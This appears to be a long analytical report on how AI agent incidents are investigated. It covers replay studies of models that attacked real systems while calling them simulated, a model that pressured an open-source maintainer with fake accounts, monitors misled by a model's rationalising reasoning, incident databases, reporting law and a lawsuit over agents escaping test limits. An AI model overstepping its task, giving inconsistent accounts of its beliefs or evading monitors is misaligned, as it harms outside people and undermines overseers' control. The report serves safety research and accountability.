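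| Test | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Read its reasoning during the incident | It clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet in 1% of cases |
| Show each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems |
| Interrupt the run and ask about harm to real systems | 13% of answers admitted possible harm, and 27% did when Anthropic called the question private |
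| Replay with added signs of a real network | At one point, statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, with no clear change in actions |
| Replay with an unambiguous statement that the network was real | The model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Replay with a reminder of the task's scope | It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier |
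| Examine its internal activity | In 19% of the actions that mentioned a simulation, descriptions of the activity indicated a real setting |

The model could have written that its surroundings were simulated because of an honest mistake, a biased judgement or indifference. The methods help to distinguish between these explanations.

Running the copies was a way to test whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. If it could not tell a real network from a simulated one, the copies should also have failed to do so. During the incident, the model described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether they were real or simulated in 27%.

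The comparison is less even than it looks, though, because the copies were answering a direct question and had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. A reader who trusts that statement has some reason to discount a single odd result, but that reason weakens as odd results accumulate over many hours.

### Asking Mythos 5 about harm

Anthropic interrupted copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers admitting that they might peaked at about 88%, shortly after the model committed to publishing the package. By action 250 it had fallen to about 15%, although the evidence of a real network kept growing. The model therefore seems to have been most able to state the danger around the time it chose the plan.

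The scaffold also influenced the answers. After it first condensed the transcript, admissions fell almost to zero and stayed there while the model published the package. They rose to about 40% after it condensed the transcript again. An investigator who asked at only one point could have reached very different conclusions about what the model believed, depending on when they asked.

Anthropic interprets the higher rate of admissions in response to the private question as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. But calling a question private may also suggest to the model that it has something to confess. Anthropic did not report testing this by asking the same private question in a run where the model had done nothing wrong.

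Other answers contradicted each other more directly. When Mythos 5 said there was some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took this back and said the setting was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less, though nothing in its surroundings had changed between the two answers.

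Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The contradictions show that at least one answer in each pair was not an honest report of a stable belief, but a model with no stable belief on the matter could also have contradicted itself.

### Replaying the decision

The replays give the best evidence on whether the model's stated view of its surroundings affected its actions. Anthropic restarted the run from action 58, before any harmful step, and from action 67, where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. It then added signs that the network was real or simulated to what the model had just read.

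Added realism made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that the target might be real, but its rate of actions outside the test environment changed little. The rate stayed between about 74% and 89% at action 58 and at about 45% at action 67. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or "a very complete simulation", and that it was "proceeding regardless".

If the model acted as it did because it honestly believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. But writing that a target *might* be real is different from concluding that it is. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned the original route. The prospect of real harm therefore had some effect on the model's conduct, but the model had to be nearly certain of harm before it would stop. This supports the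 finding of recklessness even if the model sincerely thought it was probably in a simulation.

Anthropic also replayed the incident with a reminder of the task's scope inserted as a message from the user. The model never stopped without the reminder, but it stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn had followed, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

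Distance may not be the only explanation. If the intervening turns were the model's original ones, the model was reading a record in which it had apparently already ignored the reminder, and models tend to keep behaving as they did earlier in a transcript. Either explanation is a reason to block forbidden actions in software instead of relying on an instruction given earlier in the run.

### What the internals added

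Anthropic read the model's activations with natural language autoencoders and a second tool that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. The second tool found signals for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the setting simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own and only a weak sign of unstated doubts. The autoencoders described the setting as real in 44 of 234 relevant actions, but Anthropic gives no comparison rate for runs in which the setting was simulated.

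Some descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions included phrases like "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic found stable signals of this kind in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. It notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may restate the text rather than reveal a hidden motive. Without the replays, this evidence would not have justified a new diagnosis.

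### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

The same methods pointed to a different fault in Opus 4.7. When Anthropic asked the model whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time. Because the site was reachable and had the right name, the model usually guessed that the organisers of the exercise had an arrangement with the company.

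Anthropic replayed the moment with different edits:

| Version of the transcript | Any contact with the real site | Changes, scans or attempts to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made little, as one would expect if the model already accepted that it was.

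The published percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests that each version was replayed 48 times. With 48 replays per version, the registration record could have lowered the rate of contact by as much as 21 points or raised it by as much as 17, so the result does not rule out a moderate effect. The effect of the notice is too large to be due to chance.

The model questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorisation, unprompted, in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. So it could apply the rule when someone brought it up. A developer who had read only its reasoning might have tried to make it better at recognising real systems, which would not have fixed the problem.

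### A lucky stop

The research model's decision to stop had been the most encouraging finding in the July report. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always did when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the setting was real. The real name therefore influenced the model, but the model would usually have continued despite it.

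A low stopping rate at one moment does not show that the model would have continued indefinitely. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack in every stretch of ten actions, it would have a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions depended on one another, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

This model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. During those tests, it judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real network, while a separate copy judged that 66% of the same evidence did. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because here both the model and the copy were actively judging the evidence. Replays of the deliberation reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

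When asked follow-up questions, the model always conceded at least partly that it had been biased. But Anthropic had told the model it was explaining away contrary results, then asked whether that was biased. Agreement with such a leading question is weak evidence without a control in which the accusation is false.

Another edit revealed a cause in the setup, which had shut down the model's target after 24 hours and left the model with a task it could not complete. When Anthropic added an instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to leave a task that had become impossible. In both runs, a working way to end the task would probably have prevented the harm without any change to the weights.

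### The reviewer that accepted the excuse

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcripts and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

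The monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated, and Anthropic's July report also relied too heavily on them. In OpenAI's earlier research, by contrast, access to the reasoning made a monitor much better at catching cheating. The reasoning helps a monitor when a model writes openly about what it is doing, but misleads it when the model has rationalized its behavior.

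Removing the reasoning does not always help either. In the research model's run, the monitor flagged the passages where the model recognised the harm it had caused, but no commands, tool results or user messages. An investigator can run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person read the transcripts where the results differ.

### The network and the model as causes

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents reflect a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. All four happened in exercises from one supplier, and the models had received false information about their surroundings. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network, and calls the configuration error their "proximate cause". Strictly, the proximate cause of each was the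 model's last step before the harm, and the open network was a contributing factor.

Both the open network and the model pass the but-for test. Anthropic gave nine models the Mythos 5 transcript up to action 67, with the network equally open in every case, and sampled one more turn from each. Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time, and most of the others did so between 33% and 47% of the time. Opus 4.8 went ahead about 20% of the time, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never did.

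The formula for the probability of necessity gives a lower bound of (77 − 40) / 77, or 48%, when Mythos 5 is replaced with a model that goes ahead 40% of the time. Replacing it with Opus 4.8 gives a lower bound of 74%. These figures apply only to the decision at that step and depend on which model the investigator chooses for comparison.

They also probably exaggerate the difference. Anthropic chose this transcript because Mythos 5 had misbehaved in it, and only Mythos 5 was continuing its own text. Opus 4.7 likewise did worst on its own transcript. The research model almost never held back on its own transcript, and neither did Opus 5, which did so well at action 67.

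Isolating the network, like narrowing the shop's credential, protects against any model, but only in that one setting. It does not protect a customer who gives Mythos 5 a difficult task on a connected machine. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says its production safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents, so the absence of those safeguards from the tests was another contributing factor.

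The prompt remains the least examined possible cause. In July, Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were in scope would likely have kept the models off the internet. Later replays support this for the points at which Anthropic inserted reminders. But the September report describes no replay of the whole task without the false sentence about internet access, so it cannot show how much of Mythos 5's conviction came from that sentence.

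### How firm the findings are

Other AI models did most of the scoring. Anthropic wrote the classifiers and read flagged outputs, but could not check them all. It has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict in one will usually be too strict in the other. The absolute rates are less dependable. In the comparison of nine models, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time from action 67. In the experiment with signs of realism, it was scored as taking harmful actions in about 45% of unedited replays from the same point. The two experiments used different measures and lengths, so neither figure can be taken as the model's general rate of misbehavior.

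Anthropic nevertheless says it trusts the models' reasoning and their answers to questions the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is odd given the July mistake. The replays should carry more weight on the narrower question of what changed the models' actions.

But the replays began partway through the runs, so earlier misconduct may have carried over into them. To avoid this, Anthropic also ran new exercises from the beginning in simulated settings. Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of these runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

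But those settings really were simulated. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake, and in the other 24% it thought the systems were real but the people were bots or actors. It never wrote in a harmful run that both were real. An inference that was biased in July may have been justified here, if the simulation was recognizable. The AI model that ran each exercise was also trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates.

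In a second set of simulations, models could finish ordinary software tasks only by breaking out of a restricted environment. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its chart shows Mythos 5 at 59% and Sonnet 4.6 at 70%. Mythos 5 stands out clearly in the security exercises and less clearly elsewhere.

Finally, Anthropic was investigating itself. The revised diagnosis is more credible because it is less flattering than the first, and the company published Mythos 5's transcript so that others could check its interpretation. The company's more reassuring judgements, such as that the incidents do not represent a new kind of misalignment, deserve more scrutiny. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and even about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

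### A second incident, another investigator

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a partial outside check. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) treats the security of its test environment and the model's alignment as separate contributing causes, and says that no real-world harm resulted.

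Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that run for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the scaffold's summary of the earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued in all 25 replays, where continuing includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25.

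This fits Anthropic's finding that the model's actions don't always match its statements. It also suggests that clear information is less effective in an old summary than in the latest message, although the two experiments differed in other ways. The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which Järviniemi and colleagues replaced with neutral ones before every test. A scaffold can thus make a model's doubtful conclusion part of the background information for its next few hundred steps.

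The institute's researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in 90% of its answers, although many human developers keep such files. None of the bad arguments favoured the opposite conclusion, partly because the maintainer was real and it is easier to argue soundly for a true conclusion. Mythos 5 also used bad arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, which is more telling because it means a lack of ability does not explain them.

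In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Claude models raised it much more often, and suspecting a test generally leads models not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the decline to better alignment.

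The institute used different edits on a different run and reached the same main diagnosis as Anthropic. But its work is not fully independent of Anthropic's, because the two groups shared findings throughout. The institute was also investigating an incident in its own test.

### METR's investigation

In July, Anthropic was discussing an outside review in which METR would see all the transcripts and run the relevant models itself. By September, the two had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gave METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI has said it is also giving METR its transcripts.

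METR does not appear to have published a report on these incidents by early December 2026, so it is not yet known whether METR accepts the revised diagnosis. Two other METR publications about Anthropic from the same autumn are easy to mistake for one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a company document. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. For that assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions freely.

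If METR gets to run the models, it can attempt replays, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not. It would be especially useful to replay the original exercise from its first step with the sentence about having no internet access removed.

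## Incident databases, reporting duties and outside investigators

Few incidents are investigated as thoroughly as the Claude models' break-ins. For most, the only public record is an incident database entry based on what journalists or users happened to report. Several laws now also require companies to report serious incidents to a public authority.

### What an entry holds

The main public collections differ in how cases reach them and in what they count:

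| Collection | How cases arrive | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Public submissions, which editors review | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Automated search of news media | Harm to which an AI system directly or indirectly led |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions | Public events that caused or could have caused harm |
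| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Public submissions | Weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not they did harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Entries from AIID | AIID's cases, with labels from a language model |

An AIID entry collects news reports about one incident and names the alleged developer, deployer and victims. Editors can add labels from several classification schemes, and Sidhu and colleagues describe two that concern causes. The first, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the system's purpose, its technology and the technical fault that made it misbehave. Coders mark each label "known" or "potential" to separate findings from guesses. The second, from MIT, records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. AIID hosts both schemes and others that classify harms, but nobody has applied any of them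 to the whole database.

Sidhu and colleagues warn that reasonable coders may classify the same incident differently because the categories overlap, but they give no figure for how often this happens. The annotators of the MAST failure taxonomy agreed very well, but they were experts with full transcripts. A volunteer with three news articles is in a much weaker position to classify an incident. Even if two volunteers agree, it might be only because they read the same articles.

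Aviation has a similar scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. According to Ezell and colleagues, it sorts causes into four levels, from the unsafe act up to the organisation's habits. Aviation coders can usually work from a completed investigation. Ezell and colleagues point out that AI incident databases, by contrast, depend on voluntary, public information and so usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought.

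### One deletion, seen from its entries

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows how much this matters. The OECD's monitor has an entry on it. From the entry and the press coverage, a reader can answer some causal questions but not others:

| Question | Can public sources answer it? |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Yes, it deleted the production database and its backups |
| Did the agent's access token allow the deletion? | Yes, or the command would have failed |
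| Would a token without deletion rights have prevented the loss? | Yes, by that route |
| Were the project's safety rules still in the agent's input when it sent the command? | No, this needs the assembled input |
| Would a clearer task have prevented the command? | No, this needs replays |
| Would another model have sent it? | No, this needs replays with other models |
| Did training make the model more likely to send it? | No, this needs the developer's records and models |

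The clear answers in public entries are about permissions, so the entries can support advice to limit what agents may delete, but they contain very little information about models.

MIT's scheme would add little. The timing is clear, since the agent was in use, but coders could disagree about intention. The agent meant to send the command but probably did not expect to destroy a company's data, so one coder could choose "intentional" and another "unintentional". Neither label would show whether the fault was in the weights, prompt, scaffold or environment. A coder who relied on the OECD's summary, which attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, would blame the agent's understanding, while one who had read that the token was in an unrelated file might blame access control.

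Labels such as "misaligned" or "rogue" need particular caution because a database entry often records little more than the model's action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not establish misalignment, since the model may have had a benign reason for it.

### Why the counts mislead

Researchers have used the databases to study which harms recur and how companies respond to them. Entry counts are much less suitable for comparing products or ranking causes.

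The first difficulty is that outsiders usually don't know how often people use each system, because only the companies have the task counts and they seldom publish them. Suppose one coding agent has 20 entries and a rival has 5. If the first agent completed 10 million tasks and the rival 1 million, the first had 2 reported incidents per million tasks and the rival had 5, so the agent with fewer entries had the higher rate.

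Press coverage also affects which cases enter incident databases. For example, agents might delete 1,000 live databases in a year, 900 after misreading an ambiguous request and 100 in defiance of an explicit ban. Because defiance makes a better story, journalists might cover 20% of those cases but only 1% of the misreadings. An incident database built from their reports would then contain 20 acts of defiance and 9 misreadings, so defiance would account for 69% of the entries but only 10% of the deletions. Adding more entries from the same coverage would not reduce this bias.

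Some incidents never reach anyone who could report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If the operators' own monitors miss that many, the public record must omit far more. Also, no widely used system collects near misses, which aviation and other dangerous industries treat as an important source of warnings.

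It isn't clear what counts as one incident. Several articles about one event can produce duplicate entries if an editor or a clustering program fails to match them, and separate events can be wrongly combined into one entry. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs in many deployments of one model is one incident or many. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as about 700 incidents (one for each agent's decision to join in), or as one episode in a series that began months earlier. Each way of counting is defensible, but a chart that mixes them is meaningless.

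Better reporting would not solve a further problem with calculating each cause's share of incidents. An incident usually has several but-for causes, so a coder must either list them all, which makes the shares add up to more than 100%, or choose one. A chart in which "model error" accounts for 40% of incidents may mostly reflect which causes the coders chose.

### Drawing a fault tree from a news story

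Some researchers try to learn more from the entries by analysing them one at a time. Simon Mylius demonstrated this in 2024 by having language models read incident reports and propose causes for a fault tree, a safety engineering diagram with the harm at the top and the conditions that could produce it branching out below. An AND gate means all the conditions under it must hold, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

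For the shop, a simple tree would be:

*live database lost = delete command AND full-rights credential AND no confirmation step*

*delete command = ambiguous request OR false error message*

The tree is useful because it shows which repairs block the most routes to the loss. Two minimal combinations of conditions lead to the loss, one with the ambiguous request and one with the false error. Both include the credential, so narrowing it blocks both routes.

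But the OR gate is a guess. If the agent would have deleted the live database only when both the request and the error message misled it, the gate should be an AND, and correcting either one would have prevented the loss. Finding out which gate is right would require replaying the incident, because a news story doesn't contain enough information to tell, and a language model reading it can add only general knowledge of how software fails.

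A fault tree that a model draws from an incident database entry is a list of hypotheses. An investigator can use it to decide which records to request while they still exist. It should not be added to the database as a finding, because researchers who later count causes would then be counting the model's guesses.

### What the law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in machines. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may file an incomplete report and add to it later.

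The provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is a sensible but limited protection for evidence. It requires notice rather than permission and may not cover an emergency repair, such as OpenAI's replacement of the software store that held its agents' message board.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that developers of the most powerful models can use to show they meet the AI Act's requirements. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories must include what they know in an initial report and note what is missing.

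California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents". Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such deception even if no one has been hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but its final version adopts California's definition.

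| Rule | Deadline for the report | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk duties from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU code of practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | In use |
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
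| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 73 is in another chapter, so its date may not have changed. But the rules that classify systems as "high-risk" are in the delayed part, so the reporting duty probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

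Neither of the incidents with the best public evidence clearly falls under these rules. The attack on Hugging Face came from models under test, not from a high-risk product on the market. It injured nobody, and it is debatable whether the agents' deception, which was mostly aimed at an automated scorer, subverted the developer's controls and materially raised the risk of catastrophe under SB 53. Nobody would have to report the shop's deletion, because an ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system and a small shop's lost orders are not a catastrophe.

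The EU's reporting deadlines generally run from the moment the company becomes aware of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring finds out later and can report later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the agents' first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible.

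### No method and no standard of proof

None of these rules prescribes a method for finding causes or states how likely a cause must be before a company may name it. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues made this complaint about the third draft of the EU code, which required signatories to describe the chain of events and conduct a "root cause analysis". The EU had not explained how to do one or what information it should rest on. SB 53 requires only a short, plain statement of what happened and why the incident qualifies.

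Article 73 comes closest to setting a threshold by requiring a report when there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, or a suspicion of one where someone has died. This threshold determines when a company must report, not what it may conclude. It is right to keep it low, since an authority that waited for the ATSB's 66% would hear about many incidents too late. But a provisional answer may become the official one. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies using the European Commission's draft template answer "What is the likely cause?" at the start and give root causes in the final report. If a company never updates its first answer, the authority will have the same kind of guess on file that appears in press reports.

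Anthropic's first report on the break-ins would have met a 15-day deadline, but a regulator who closed the file in August would have missed the company's later finding about the model's recklessness.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a common reporting template and monitoring guidelines, which would make reports easier to compare. It would also help to require companies to state their evidence for each cause, for example "timing only" or "200 replays with and without the instruction". Readers could then judge each claim, and lawmakers wouldn't have to prescribe a method that new models might soon make obsolete.

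### METR's 44 incidents

An organisation with private access can avoid some of the problems of incident databases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their raw chains of thought. It also catalogued 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention.

According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, they came from three sources:

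| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies had shared | 18 |
| Public documents, including 21 incidents from Anthropic's and 3 from OpenAI's | 24 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

More than half of this catalogue was already public, and only two incidents came from companies' private files. METR had to omit far more than it included. In its own tests, it found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it picked the most interesting ones after a quick review.

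METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. The scores are based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five incidents involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. These scores are more informative than MIT's three labels because they describe conduct that a developer can try to prevent, but they don't identify what caused it.

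Claude Opus 4.7 did the detailed grading. Seven of the incidents came from Anthropic's documentation for that model, so the grader was judging conduct like its own, as the AI analysts did in the Hugging Face case. Having another developer's model grade the incidents too would have been an easy check.

Anthropic's documents supplied 21 of the 44 incidents, or 48%, because Anthropic described more individual incidents in enough detail for METR to use. This share doesn't show that Claude misbehaves more than its rivals, since a company that published nothing would have had no incidents in the count.

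METR also reports that no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been less likely to enter the catalogue. METR accepts that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not notice.

### What METR wants investigators to ask

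In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

One group of questions concerns the misbehaviour itself. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people, colluded, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would need new experiments to answer that last question, because a transcript can't show what an agent would have done.

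The other group of questions concerns causes: whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the root cause. The last question matters because a company can reduce a behaviour without understanding it.

METR matches these questions with requests for access:

| Access | What investigators could do with it |
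|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Replay the incident and measure the effect of each edit |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Reconstruct events and find the cases that a selected sample omits |
| Interviews with staff | Learn what people knew, changed or switched off |
| AI classifiers run over the training data | Count how often similar behaviour occurred in training |
| Models trained without part of the data | Test whether that part contributed to the behaviour |

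METR describes the last as helpful for especially thorough investigations, but it would also be the most expensive. The Hugging Face investigators had interviews and, by their third visit, most of the transcripts, but none of the rest for the main model.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a shorter one first, to give the public the basic facts. The full investigation's timeline fits poorly with a 15-day legal deadline, but the two stages would suit a system of provisional and final reports. METR also asks what "motives" drove the misbehaviour. This wording is a weakness, because an investigator who starts by looking for a motive may overlook a missing tool or a misleading instruction. Replaying the incident with different setups as well as different models would guard against this.

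### Voluntary access and compulsory powers

METR can't compel companies to give it all this access. In the Frontier Risk Report, it is unusually frank about the concessions it made in return for cooperation. Any company could leave the project without public notice before it approved the release of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

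The arrangement also had benefits. Companies could not veto the whole report, as they could under some of METR's earlier agreements, and METR got access to internal models that no outsider had a right to test. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is partly good practice. But one reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, and readers cannot tell whether a company had nothing embarrassing to hide or METR agreed to omit the embarrassing details.

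Transport investigators such as the ATSB and the NTSB can compel people to hand over evidence, so they do not depend on goodwill. In exchange, the law limits what others may do with the results. For example, the NTSB's finding of probable cause is not admissible in a suit for damages, though lawyers may still use it as a guide. These limits give witnesses less reason to stay silent. The NTSB is not fully independent, because it relies on engineers from the manufacturers and airlines it is investigating, who know the equipment best.

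The EU has moved some way towards compelling companies to cooperate with investigators. The final text of the Digital Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026) gives the Commission's AI Office direct powers over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The office can also appoint outside experts and order a company to preserve data and give access to its systems. A company that refuses risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

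On paper this covers much of METR's list, and the power to preserve data would be valuable on the first day of an investigation. But it has two important weaknesses. Inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, while the leading American developers do much of their research and training elsewhere. The AI Office is also an enforcer, whose inspections can lead to fines. The text restricts the use of the information to the purposes of the AI Act, but these include punishment, so an engineer who would tell the ATSB about a mistake may want a lawyer before telling the AI Office.

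The best arrangement for finding causes would probably give investigators a legal right to the models and records, and keep the investigation separate from assigning blame, as transport investigators do. Some material should stay confidential, since publishing a working attack or a model's raw reasoning could do harm, but investigators can still publish their questions, their methods and the number of replays. The company should not control whether an investigation continues or which findings are made public.

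### Foreseeable harm and engineering causes

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state argues in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

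Foreseeability depends on what a company could have expected given what it knew at the time, so the court can decide it without learning why the agents attacked. If investigators eventually show that impossible tasks led the agents to cheat, or that training had rewarded breaking out of test environments, the finding would help engineers decide what to change in the next model. The state may need to show only that OpenAI knew its models could attack networks and sometimes escaped their limits, and that better isolation would have prevented this attack.

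The two inquiries also need different evidence. Emails, warnings from staff and internal policies can show what OpenAI knew, but they reveal little about the models' weights. Replays can show that removing the impossible tasks reduces the attacks, but not that anyone at OpenAI should have predicted this. The claim about deceptive statements depends on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards, so it could succeed even if the cause of the attack remained unknown.

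The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An engineer can use all of these cases, because comparing them might show what they have in common. Foreseeability, however, depends on when OpenAI learned of each case. An escape it knew about in June is evidence that it had been warned, but one it found in August, while looking back through its logs, is not. The opening of the complaint does not separate the two.

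The figure also suggests how incomplete voluntary collections are. METR's catalogue covered several companies and contained 44 incidents, only three of them from OpenAI's public documents. The gap is large, although the numbers are not directly comparable because the definitions and periods differ.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the behaviour, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major lab had identified (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). To an engineer, a problem at every lab suggests a shared cause, such as the labs' training methods, rather than one company's mistake. This helps OpenAI less in court, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

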